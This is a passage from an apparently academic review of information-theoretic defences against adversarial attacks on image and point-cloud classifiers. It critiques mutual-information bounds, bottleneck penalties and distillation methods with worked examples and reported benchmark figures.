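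I(X′;Ŷ′) ≈ I(X;Ŷ′) + I(δ;Ŷ′).

This assumes that the two terms on the right overlap little. But an attacker computes δ from the image, so the overlap can be large. If an attack reverses every prediction by adding one pattern to every cat image and another to every dog image, each term on the right is 1 bit, and the left-hand side is also 1 bit.

Even so, the measured gains are substantial. On ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes, a PointNet classifier had 34.3% accuracy under PGD without a defence, 80.2% with an earlier training method and 84.7% with the new one. The table shows the mean average precision, in per cent, of a PointPillars network detecting pedestrians in the driving dataset KITTI under a repeated gradient attack.

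| Training | Score under attack |
|---|---|
| No defence | 30.6 |
| Adversarial training | 37.6 |
| With the information penalty | 43.4 |
| With the penalty and a curriculum | 51.4 |

Darabi and colleagues added a curriculum that introduces the adversarial terms gradually, because the penalty conflicted with accurate prediction and the network forgot what it had learnt. Here the curriculum adds more than the penalty does, but the paper does not test the curriculum without the penalty.

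### Maximising worst-case information

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, want the representation to keep as much information as possible under attack. They define its vulnerability as the largest drop in mutual information that an attacker can cause by moving each input by at most ε:

RV = maximum over X′ of [ I(X;Z) − I(X′;Z′) ].

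Subtracting RV from I(X;Z) gives the worst-case mutual information, W. For K equally common classes, they prove that any classifier that uses the representation has an adversarial error rate of at least

1 − (W + 1)/log₂ K,

with W in bits. If W is 1 bit and there are ten classes, an attacker can cause errors on at least 40% of images, however good the final layer is.

High worst-case information is therefore necessary for robustness, but the theorem does not show that it is sufficient. With ten classes, the bound falls to zero at 2.32 bits of worst-case information, and a hidden layer usually carries far more than that. With two classes, the bound is never above zero. A representation that copies the pixels has as much information as possible under any attack, but leaves the whole problem of robust classification to the next layer.

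Even where vulnerability is informative, it can be very small. Suppose a representation is a single bit that indicates which side of a threshold an input lies on. Half the inputs lie on each side, and the attacker can push 10% of all inputs across the threshold from either side. Pushing everything in the same direction changes the split from 50–50 to 60–40, which lowers the information from 1 bit to 0.97. An attacker who pushes each input towards the wrong answer can do more damage. For the two normally distributed classes that Zhu and colleagues analyse, this would raise the error rate by 10 to 20 percentage points.

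In practice, they maximise an estimate of worst-case mutual information without using labels. They compute the estimate with MINE, which is unreliable when mutual information is high. They report that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, classifiers with less vulnerable representations tended to be more robust. This correlation is better evidence for the method than the theorem, whose bound is usually zero for such networks.

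### Label information and residual information

If Z depends on the label only through the image, one can split the mutual information exactly. Expanding the information that X and Y jointly carry about Z in two orders gives

I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

Once the image is known, the label adds nothing about Z, so I(Y;Z|X) is zero and

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

The first term on the right is the label information. The second is the residual information, which distinguishes images within a class. SHADE and the conditional entropy bottleneck both aim to reduce the second term. The table shows both terms, in bits, for five ways of encoding the four images. Images a and b show cats, and c and d show dogs.

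| Encoding | I(X;Z) | Label information | Residual information | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same code for all images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One code for a and b, another for c and d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One code for a and c, another for b and d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate code for each image | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random choice between two codes for each class | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The second and third encodings have the same I(X;Z) and the same H(Z), but one determines the label and the other carries no information about it. The last two have the same H(Z) but differ in residual information, because the extra bit in the random encoding is noise. H(Z|Y) does not solve the problem either, because it is zero for both the best encoding in the table and the constant one, and it counts noise as residual information.

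The entropies of the output are no better, since neither involves the true label. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 90% for every image. Another gives "cat" a probability of 90% for images a and c, and 10% for b and d. In both networks, the average softmax entropy is 0.47 bits and the entropy of the sampled label over the dataset is 1 bit. But the sampled label carries 0.53 bits about the true label in the first network and none in the second. A method meant to raise one part of the information and lower the other needs at least two terms, one of which must use the true labels.

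Separating label information from residual information explains much of the disagreement. The bottleneck methods are meant to reduce residual information, but not label information. The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues also holds with worst-case information about the label in place of worst-case information about the input. This version is at least as tight and does not require residual information. For a known task, one can therefore aim for both high label information under attack and low residual information. For unknown tasks, it makes sense to keep more information, because nobody knows which of it will be residual. This second case fits the work of Zhu and colleagues, who train without labels, and that of Terzi and colleagues, whose robust features had their advantage on new tasks.

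Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, offer some evidence for an intermediate amount of information. They trained networks with different penalties on I(X;Z) and plotted the information each representation kept about the label against the total it kept about the input. The most robust networks were at the knee of the curve, where further compression starts to remove a lot of label information. When every image has one correct label, as in Kolchinsky and colleagues' analysis, the representation at the knee of the ideal curve has all the label information and no residual information. The curves depend on estimates of mutual information, so the exact position of the knee is less certain than the overall pattern.

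However, low residual information on clean images is not enough for robustness. The standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined got only about 5% of clean images wrong, so its hard label can carry at most 0.46 bits of residual information about them, yet an attacker could still change every correct prediction.

High label information under attack isn't enough either. If an attack turns every "cat" prediction into "dog" and every "dog" into "cat", the predictions still carry 1 bit about the true label. Someone who knew about the attack could recover every label by reversing the predictions, but the classifier itself would always be wrong. The same final layer has to work on both clean and perturbed images, and mutual information does not measure whether it does.

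### Recent evidence

Adversarial training can also destroy the label information it is meant to protect. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained detectors to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. With adversarial training, every detector they tried stayed at around 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. In a ResNet-50, their estimate of I(Y;Z) stayed near zero throughout training. The same architecture did not collapse when they trained it to distinguish dogs from cats.

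The near-zero estimate does little to explain the failure, because a detector that guesses has almost no label information by definition. The detectors may fail because image generators leave traces faint enough for a small perturbation to hide. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations of the same size moved the features of ordinary detectors further than those of the dog-and-cat network.

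Their own defence leaves the ordinary detector unchanged and reverses its answer when an image appears to be under attack. One sign of an attack is a softmax entropy outside a normal range. Attacks that used the detector's gradients tended to produce unusually low entropy, while attacks without gradients often produced high entropy. A rule that flagged only high or only low entropy would therefore miss one of the two groups.

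In a paper from January 2026, Westphal and colleagues tested whether I(X;Z) reflects the effect of attacks during training. They trained small tanh networks on MNIST with a single-step attack that could change each pixel by 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0, where 1.0 is the full range from black to white. The strongest attack severely hindered learning. Their synergy-based penalty stayed high under that attack and fell quickly when training went well, but the standard term, I(X;Z), was nearly the same for all three attacks.

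This result fits the view that total information is a poor guide to robustness, but the estimator may also be responsible. It sorted the activations of 20 units into 30 bins each, so the estimate may have stayed near its limit of log N, as binned estimates do in wide layers. The synergy-based term also depends on how well predictions match the labels, so any failure to learn would change it. The attack can also turn every pixel black or white, which is well outside the usual limits for adversarial examples.

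Some recent methods are named after the information bottleneck but do not measure information. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small student network to imitate larger teacher networks. It extends a method that uses one adversarially trained teacher by adding a second teacher trained on clean images. In place of I(X;Z), the loss contains the squared distance between the student's features and the teachers' features. On CIFAR-10, one version had 84.02% clean accuracy and 51.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.25% and 51.81% for the single-teacher method.

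The second teacher thus improved clean accuracy slightly and left robustness almost unchanged. The squared distance does not favour features with less information, although Takahashi and colleagues describe it as the compression term of the loss. If robust features are nearly invertible, as Terzi and colleagues argue, a student that copies them closely will also retain much of the detail in the image.
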